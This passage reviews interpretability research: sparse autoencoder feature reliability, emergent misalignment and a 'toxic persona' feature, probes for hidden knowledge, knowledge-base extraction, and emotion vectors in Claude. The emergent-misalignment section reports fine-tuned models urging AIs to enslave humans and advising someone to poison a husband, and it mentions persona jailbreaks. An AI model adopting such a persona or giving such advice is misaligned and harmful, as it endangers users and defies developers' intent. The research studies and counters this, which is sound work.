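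The SAEs in this study worked on document embeddings from a separate model, so they have the same limitation as BERTopic. An SAE trained on the writing model's own hidden states would give more direct evidence. However, its training objective treats any set of vectors as sums of theme directions, so it will return such directions whether or not the model computes with them.

### Features in random transformers

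In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing. For 100 features from each SAE, another language model read passages on which the feature was active and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to judge whether the words highlighted in other passages activate the feature.

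In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. When Heap and colleagues ran trained models with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, scores fell almost to chance. High scores therefore required a consistent vector for each token but not a trained model.

Features in the random models tended to be active on only one token or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained models were active on a wider variety of tokens. An average score can hide this difference because it is easy to write an accurate explanation for a feature that responds only to "clock". According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed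 them partly to the automatic explanation method. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores don't prove that SAEs find learned features in trained models.

Other methods can separate trained from random models more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for meaning in a model's individual dimensions without using an SAE. Its unsupervised search found no features in two untrained models and one in a third, and that one grouped unrelated words such as "widely" and "installed".

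### Whether a second SAE finds the same features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both methods gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The SAEs shared 42% of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M and 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

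Some unshared features had convincing explanations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE was active on small groups of characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. Someone who trained only the second SAE might not have listed court citations among the model's concepts.

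The overlap depends heavily on the settings, much as topics depend on how many the analyst requests. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched between SAEs with 512 features, but only 54.5% matched between SAEs with 32,768 features, which also allowed more to be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none with 256.

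Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

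The unstable features from different SAEs lay largely within the same lower-dimensional region of the hidden states, like different axes drawn on the same plane, so they weren't pure noise. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) similarly found nearly identical overall results from SAEs with three different random starts, even though their individual features differed. A theme without its own feature in a second SAE may therefore still be represented there by a combination of other features.

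### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs can score well without learning the right features. They made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four SAE designs they tried accounted for about 71% of the variation in this data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Most of the recovered directions were the common ones. An SAE trained on a language model could likewise reconstruct the model's hidden states well and still miss the rarer themes.

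They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping some of their parts at or near random values. In one version, each feature's direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones on explanation accuracy (0.87 against 0.90) and matched them on a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The editing test checks, for example, whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. One feature in a restricted SAE received the description "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines", which would look like a meaningful theme in a report.

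These SAEs could still learn a lot while staying near random directions. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful direction at right angles to that point. Angles close to this are common in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions usually have a similarity close to 0. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, performance dropped. The share of variation explained was 0.58, compared with 0.85 for a fully trained SAE, and the editing score was 0.57–0.62.

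Completely fixed directions performed as well as trained ones in a test that used the single best feature to identify a concept such as sentiment. At one setting, both reached 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. An SAE with 73,728 features is likely to contain some that match a given concept by chance, so finding one that fits "grief" is weak evidence that the SAE has recovered a concept from the model.

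Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The measures may also be too crude to detect real differences. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. The others were noisy and often poor at distinguishing one SAE from another. Training can make a large difference to reconstruction, at least. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied SAEs to embeddings of satellite observations. For one of the two embedding models, trained SAEs left 8.4% of the variation unexplained, compared with 47% for fixed random directions.

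Clusters found inside a model can therefore reflect the tool or the input text, just as clusters in its output can. A "time and loss" feature might exist because clocks and grief occur together in the SAE's training text, or because of the SAE's random starting point. The feature would be stronger evidence that the model encodes this grouping if it reappeared in SAEs with other starting points and was active on mourning scenes without clocks. Training another SAE on a randomized copy of the model would show whether the text alone could produce a similar feature.

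## A misaligned persona found in both text and activations

Even a feature that reappears in every SAE might have no effect on what a model writes. OpenAI used steering to test for such an effect while investigating the villainous theme in some models' answers after training on faulty computer code.

### Hostile answers from a coding dataset

In early 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. Nothing in the data labeled the code as unsafe. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that, when asked about other subjects, the model wrote that AIs should enslave humans and advised someone fed up with a husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment"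 means behavior that conflicts with human values or with what developers intend.

The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a small selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

The flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. This contrast may depend on the model, because Nadaf did not find it in the answers of the smaller Qwen2.5 14B. Versions of that model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and versions trained on the course material did so 4.5–8.0% of the time.

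These results support a tendency claim, but they don't show whether fine-tuning changed one thing that affects many subjects or separately made enslavement, poisoning and fraud more likely. The same question was unresolved for the goblins and pigeons in GPT-5.5's answers.

### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first showed that broad misalignment can arise without training on code. They had GPT-4o write wrong answers to questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. Every set produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

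To look for what had changed inside the model, they then used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on hidden states from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. Its features therefore describe patterns that were present before the model was fine-tuned on bad advice.

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that might draw out misaligned answers, and averaged the strength of each feature.
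2. They ranked the features by how much they had increased, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
4. For each of the 40, they found the greatest steering strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects.
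5. They read the texts on which those ten features were most active.

The feature with the strongest effect was number 10 in the ranking, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a German fighter pilot in the Second World War who joked about firing on a crowd in a market square. In chat logs, it was most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that assign the model a rule-breaking character. The feature's peak strength was higher on a randomly chosen jailbreak of this kind than on a randomly chosen ordinary prompt about 96% of the time. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

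The increase in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. The increase also appeared at a lower share of bad training examples than the theme did. At 5%, the feature was already clearly more active, but the model's answers to the 44 questions showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

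### Steering and retraining

Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it write like a comic-book villain. When asked to design a religion, it proposed one built on controlling other people's lives. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models made their answers less hostile. OpenAI's research summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that the subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

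*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach on four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature related to harmful jailbreak characters produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning on bad advice produced them no more than 35% of the time in any of the four models. Subtracting a feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B reduced their rate of misaligned answers to about 1%.

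Wang and colleagues also found a reason why training on incorrect advice would strengthen the toxic persona feature. Steering the original model with this feature made it better at predicting every set of incorrect advice and worse at predicting almost every set of correct advice. Fine-tuning rewards better predictions, so strengthening the feature is one way to learn the task. If the feature also affects answers about money, religion and marriage, the villainous style will spread to those subjects.

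This evidence supports a use claim. The texts that activate the feature suggested what it would do, and steering then changed the model's answers as expected, even on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data. From the answers alone, researchers could have guessed that the model had acquired something like a villainous character, but they couldn't have ruled out many separate changes.

Wang and colleagues reversed most of the effect by retraining the insecure-code model. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, but some effects of the earlier training remained. The toxic persona feature was still more active than in the original model, and the model wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

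Quick recovery can be largely due to differences in answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a misaligned Qwen model recovered after about 40 examples of safe financial advice. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the lengths matched. They did not test OpenAI's models, but repeating the retraining on those models with answers of equal length would show whether they have the same problem.

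### Whether the model relies on the direction

Adding a direction to the model's activations shows that the direction can produce villainous answers, but not that it normally produces them in the fine-tuned model, where they could have another cause.

Subtracting the direction is a better test, but it isn't the same as removing it. Suppose v has length 1 and a hidden state has a position of 3 along it. Subtracting 5v moves the position to −2, which may push the model toward unusually kind answers whatever was making it hostile. Ablation instead removes exactly what is there:

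h ← h − (h·v)v

This sets the position to 0. Even then, a change that stops a behavior need not reverse its cause.

OpenAI's later paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features in GPT-4o that had weakened after training on bad advice. The one that weakened most is normally strongest at the marker where the assistant's reply begins. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1% in all the fine-tuned models. However, many of the features that best restored good behavior caused little misalignment when suppressed in the original model. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective, and the toxic persona features as drivers of misalignment. Vetter and colleagues likewise found that the features best at causing misalignment were not always good at suppressing it.

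Strong steering also creates hidden states that the model might never produce on its own. Wang and colleagues first steered at a strength of 0.4, or 40% of the typical length of a hidden state. If the added direction is at right angles to the hidden state, it turns that state by about 22 degrees. OpenAI's summary calls steering a "blunt instrument" and notes that answers at effective strengths were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly. The 62% rate in Gemma 3 is also well above any rate that fine-tuning produced, so the steered model does not faithfully reproduce a fine-tuned one.

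But general damage is an unlikely explanation for the villainous answers. Vetter and colleagues steered three of their models with 50 features each, chosen at random from those that had increased most during fine-tuning. At the best strength for each feature, these produced misaligned answers 0.06–0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the features selected by meaning. The latter averages are low because only about a fifth of the selected features worked at all.

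Two other studies tested reliance more directly. Nadaf had Qwen2.5 14B, before any misalignment training, read identical answers after descriptions of a reckless speaker and a cautious one. The differences in hidden states gave a small set of directions, a "persona subspace". Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied attention heads, which move information between token positions. In three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B, they found the five heads that contributed most to a misalignment direction and replaced those heads' outputs with what the original model computes for the same text. This avoids the most artificial part of steering, because the replacements are values the original model actually produces.

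The studies used different questions and judges, so the rates in this table are comparable only within a row.

| Change | Misaligned answers without it | With it | With a random counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add persona subspace to the original 14B model | 0.0% | 45.4% | none |
| Remove persona subspace throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Replace five heads, medical-advice model | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
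| Replace five heads, financial-advice model | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Replace five heads, extreme-sports model | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Removing the subspace during fine-tuning prevented misalignment, but the model also didn't give the bad advice it was being trained to give, so it may simply have failed to learn from the training. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared, even though the subspace could produce more misalignment than fine-tuning did. The remaining misalignment may come from other parts of the hidden states, or removing the subspace may have been less effective after fine-tuning.

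The head replacements are good evidence that the financial and sports models rely on those heads. The medical model relied on them less, and all three results come from only nine prompts. The heads may have functions besides contributing to the misalignment direction.

### Whether different models share the direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result without an SAE in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They averaged a model's hidden states over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. According to Wang and colleagues, adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned. The directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. In Nadaf's analysis, three of their fine-tuned models also shifted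 in nearly the same direction, with a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes.

The three models in Nadaf's comparison learned from datasets with the same format, in which a user asks for medical, financial or extreme-sports advice and gets a bad answer. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the similarity extends to code. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the insecure-code model's direction increased them to 15.28%.

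Models could share a persona even when their directions have low similarity, because an average difference between answers includes everything that distinguishes them, such as format and vocabulary. Suppose the first coordinate stands for a villainous persona, the second for advice and the third for code. The directions (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) contain the same amount of persona but have a cosine similarity of 0.1. An SAE might separate the shared part, and in GPT-4o the toxic persona feature affected models trained on both code and advice. But this doesn't explain why ablating the wrong direction made the medical model worse. Searching the OLMo models for a shared SAE feature and ablating it would test the two accounts.

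Li and colleagues also found that misalignment after fine-tuning was weaker on prompts farther from the training data. They measured distance in the original model, from each test prompt's hidden state to the average hidden state for the training prompts. The average rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of answers after fine-tuning was −0.73. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that hidden states from before fine-tuning could be used to predict alignment scores afterward.

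Li and colleagues argue that a general evil persona would not fade in this way. When they told four models to act evil, the correlation averaged −0.08, but it ranged from −0.66 in OLMo to 0.69 in Gemma. OLMo's figure is about the same as after fine-tuning. The results are evidence against a persona that is equally active on all prompts, but a persona feature that becomes stronger on prompts resembling the training data could still produce the pattern.

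### How well the word "persona" fits

The label is an interpretation of the evidence. OpenAI calls the feature a "toxic persona" in its paper and a "misaligned persona" in its summary. Steering with it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full mix of bad behavior.

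A coherent character would also describe itself consistently. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six datasets and asked each version whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The versions trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned system 96–100% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one, even though they also gave harmful answers. Each version answered 350 questions ten times, and the legal-advice version gave at least one harmful answer to 92% of them. In a preliminary analysis of activations, the directions for harmful behavior and self-description were almost at right angles, so a model's behavior could change without much change in how it describes itself, and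 vice versa.

The feature's origin is also only partly clear. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features they had found, and many were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. Wang and colleagues had a similar result with human-written wrong answers, which barely activated the toxic persona feature. Villainous subject matter may explain what the feature represents, but the form or wording of the training answers affects whether fine-tuning strengthens it.

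## Facts a model encodes but rarely writes

A fact may be present in a model's hidden states without appearing in its text, just as the toxic persona feature could strengthen before a model's answers changed. A model may therefore have learned a fact that it never writes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models for this kind of hidden knowledge.

### Ranking correct answers above incorrect ones

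A single answer is poor evidence of what a model knows, because another sample might be different. Gekhman and colleagues therefore collect many plausible answers to a question and score each one. They define the model's knowledge of the question, K, as

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

K is 1 if every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, and random scores give about 0.5.

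K depends on whether answers are scored externally or internally. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability that the model writes the answer, which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. Another, P(True), is the probability that the model says "correct" when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's hidden state for the question and answer together. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if its average K is significantly higher with the internal score than with any external one.

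One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes this bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows Gemma 2 9B's scores for two correct and three incorrect answers.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
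| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| **K** | | **2/6** | **3/6** | **6/6** |

Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives six pairs. Probability of writing orders two of them correctly, because "Volvo" ranks above "BMW Group" and "BMW engines" but below "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks below all three incorrect answers. P(True) orders three correctly, since the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" doesn't count. The probe orders all six correctly. It gives "Volvo Buses" a less than even chance of being correct, but K depends only on the order. Adding Stellantis, another incorrect answer from the study, makes K 3/8 for probability of writing, 5/8 for P(True) and 8/8 for the probe.

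### How large the gap was

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about whom a person married, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. They chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, used a different model to grade them, and added the reference answer if it was missing from the sample.

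The probe gave the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, with Gemma at 57% and Llama at 14%. These are relative differences, so an increase from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40%.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the correct answer was added to the sampled answers, the probe ranked it above every incorrect one for 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those the models always got wrong. Counting only the cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1% lowers the share to 7.2%.

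The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time. Picking the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the samples when it was missing raised it to 32.0%, but that requires already having the correct answer.

### Whether the probe measures the model's knowledge

A probe can learn a task from its own training data, which is why other researchers use control tasks. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions that did not appear in the test. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that nobody asked about in training was an answer in the test, and that nobody asked about in the test was an answer in training. The probe therefore could not learn the test facts directly from its training data. Halving that data hardly changed its performance.

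The probe could still have learned general cues, for example that spouses often have names from the same country, but its training examples rule out some shortcuts. Each question came with one correct and one incorrect answer, so recognizing easy questions would not have helped. The correct answers were also the ones the model normally gave, so a probe that had only learned to prefer likely answers would have done badly on answers the model never wrote. Researchers could check further by adding a wrong answer from the same dataset, such as the maker of a different bus, and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

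*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows why such checks are needed. When models wrote conclusions to logic problems, ten visible features of the text, including its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes on hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Names of spouses and companies contain fewer such clues, but the same baseline would be worth running on them.

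### Recognizing an answer and producing it

People can often recognize a name they couldn't recall. The probe tests this kind of recognition, while the probability of writing an answer tests production, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the difference between internal and external scores. P(True) helps to isolate it, because it is an external score that also tests recognition. It was the best external score in every setting, and much better than the others for Llama, which explains that model's small gap. But the probe still beat it in all 12 combinations, so recognition accounts for only part of the gap.

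Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar difference using only text. A model may be able to name the club where Oasis played their first gig but fail to say which band played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had learned when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models. An open question can therefore make a model seem not to know a fact that it can recognize from a list.

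### Which external scores are allowed

A model has hidden knowledge only if it encodes more than any external score can reveal. Gekhman and colleagues tested only three external scores, and a better one might close some of the gap. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* reports that correct answers often appear among a model's high-probability candidates even when the model generates a different answer or a statement of uncertainty.

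Villuri and colleagues give the clearest example of knowledge that seems hidden but is present in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3 0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time, although only half of the conclusions were valid. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.964, which is the chance that a random valid conclusion ranks above a random invalid one.

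They then looked at the margin, the model's raw score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The model outputs "yes" whenever the margin is above zero. If two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4.5 and two invalid ones have 3 and 2.5, it outputs "yes" for all four, but a cutoff of 3.75 would separate the valid from the invalid. The actual margins had a ranking score of 0.887, and moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For Qwen3 8B, the probe's ranking score was only 0.008 higher than the margin's.

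Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. That holds for their logic problems, but a misplaced cutoff can't explain the gap in factual knowledge, because K depends only on the order of the answers. Raising the margin by the same amount for every answer leaves K for P(True) unchanged. In a separate test on short mazes, which the 0.6B model only partly solved, the probe's advantage was also larger, at 0.118.

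Some reported gaps between what a model encodes and what it writes compare unlike measures. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with a ranking score of 98.2%, while the model's answers caught 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points, but a model that ranks cases almost perfectly can still miss half the hazards if its cutoff for raising an alarm is too high. According to the paper's subtitle, mechanistic methods could not correct the model's errors, so the probe's success supports the claim that the model encodes the distinction, but not that it uses the distinction when answering.

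### Newer models and more ways of asking

Calderon and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. This definition is based on the model's output, while the encoding claims in earlier sections concern hidden states. The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third.

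Part of that difference comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if the model answers all four questions in a separate set correctly. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each of the four would pass all of them 75% of the time. Comparing common and rare facts is more informative, because the same tests apply to both. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6% of those from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited.

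When allowed to reason, models designed for reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined why reasoning helps with questions that need no deduction. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On one set of questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation. Related facts in the reasoning also helped. Giving the model a short list of these facts, with reasoning turned off, restored most of the benefit measured over repeated samples.

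A fact that is missing from 1,000 direct answers may therefore appear when the model can write more before answering. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning can improve recall. These results mean that fewer facts can be found only with a probe. They don't show whether the 40% gap exists in newer models, because none of these experiments compared the models' answers with a probe's results.

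### Extracting a whole knowledge base

The most ambitious maps of a model's knowledge use only what it writes. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, built one called GPTKB from GPT-4o-mini. They began with the engineer Vannevar Bush:

1. Ask the model for facts about the subject as triples, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT).
2. Have the model pick out the named entities among the answers.
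3. Ask about each new entity in the same way, and repeat.

Ten rounds produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. This method can turn up subjects that nobody thought to include in a test. But it reaches an entity only if an earlier answer mentions it, and it records only the facts the model lists.

Hu and colleagues asked a model about Bush 100 times. One group of 52 answers averaged 21 triples but together contained 79 different ones, some of them paraphrases. Another 32 answers averaged 38 triples. A single answer therefore leaves out facts that the same model gives in other answers.

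The omissions also affect which entities appear. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) ran the extraction ten times on ancient Babylon with identical settings. Each run found about 1,670 entities. The average overlap between two runs, measured as the number of shared entities divided by the number of distinct entities across both, was 0.33. For lists of equal length, this means about half of each list appears in the other. Overlap was lowest for entities that aren't in Wikidata, a large public knowledge base. Only two of the ten runs recorded facts about the "Celestial Bull", so someone who saw only one of the other eight might conclude that the model knew nothing about it.

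Giordano and Razniewski recommend keeping only what several runs share. This makes the map more reproducible but also removes facts the model encodes and seldom writes. Changing the language of the prompt altered the results much more than rerunning the same prompt did.

Missing links between entities are just as ambiguous. Of GPTKB's 318,000 triples about spouses, only 8,000 have a matching triple in the reverse direction. The model may not have learned the reverse facts, but the results on reverse questions suggest it might recognize many of them. Some may be missing because the model used a different name for the spouse or returned nothing when asked about that person.

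*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined a later version with 100 million triples from GPT-4.1. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 60% belonged to the humanities, 0.2% to science and none to mathematics. The procedure prompts the model about named entities, so it favors people, places and works of art over methods and theorems. The sample therefore doesn't show that GPT-4.1 lacks mathematical knowledge, just as the scarcity of law in GPT-OSS's unprompted text doesn't show that it can't answer legal questions.

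Ghosh and colleagues also infer internal organization from the map. Only 22.6% of paths that led from an English entry to one in another language returned to English, which they take as strong evidence that the model organizes much of its non-English knowledge in separate clusters. However, each prompt used a name from an earlier answer, and a Japanese name alone might prompt more Japanese text. Testing their claim would require comparing hidden states for the same facts in English and the other language.

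The map can also contain things the model doesn't know. In a check of 1,000 GPTKB triples against web search results, 31% were confirmed, 61% were plausible and 7% were false. In a later version, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) merge different names for the same entity, which reduces double counting but doesn't explain why a fact is absent. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) offers the method as a web tool.

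Hu and colleagues say that methods like theirs give only a lower bound on a model's knowledge. Before concluding from a gap in such a map that the model doesn't know a fact, a researcher should ask about the missing subject by name, offer possible answers, and let the model reason. With an open model, the researcher can also compare output probabilities with a probe's results. Searching the training data would help too, though *LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of outputs and of hidden states rarely do this. If the fact is absent from the training data and none of the other tests finds it, the model probably never learned it.

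## Internal concepts that act without appearing in the text

Two studies that Anthropic published in 2026 found concepts inside Claude models that change the models' answers even when no word for the concept appears in the text. One study looked for emotions, such as desperation, and the other looked for any concept that the model could express in a single token. But a fact that a model never writes may also have no effect on anything else it does, like the neurons with outgoing weights of zero that Braun and colleagues added to their networks.

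### Emotion vectors from generated stories

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often writes as if it were pleased, worried or frustrated. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, investigated what inside the model produces this. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and computed a vector for each:

1. Sonnet 4.5 wrote one-paragraph stories about a character who feels the emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a denied scholarship or a neighbor's fence. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the model had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and thoughts.
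2. The researchers ran each story through the model and averaged the hidden states from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results over the 1,200 stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. Because every emotion has the same 100 topics, this largely cancels the subject matter.
4. They removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, which had sometimes affected the measurements for reasons unrelated to emotion.

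The vectors therefore come from generated text, but unlike the lighthouse stories, these stories served as labeled examples. The researchers asked for each emotion, so its presence in the stories isn't evidence of what the model tends to write. The stories may also have limited the result, since a vector built from them could partly reflect how the model portrays desperate people in short fiction.

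Sofroniew and colleagues then tested the vectors on other text. In large collections of documents and chats, the passages that most activated a vector illustrated the emotion it was named for. The "desperate" vector raised the model's scores for the tokens "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raised those for "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The vectors also activated on messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog had died that morning.

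In the most telling test, a user says they took Tylenol, feel great, and want help getting more. Raising the stated dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams increased the activation of the "terrified" vector in the later layers. The two messages differ by one digit and neither expresses fear, so the vector can't have been responding only to emotional vocabulary.

When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten clusters with k-means, joy and excitement fell into one cluster and sadness, grief and melancholy into another. The vectors varied most along a direction that separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, position along this direction had a correlation of 0.81 with rated pleasantness. They don't find this surprising, and they expect an ordinary embedding model might produce similar structure from the stories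 or even from the emotion words alone. Clustering text might therefore arrange the emotions roughly as the model does, but it would reveal little about this particular model, because people's ratings have much the same structure.

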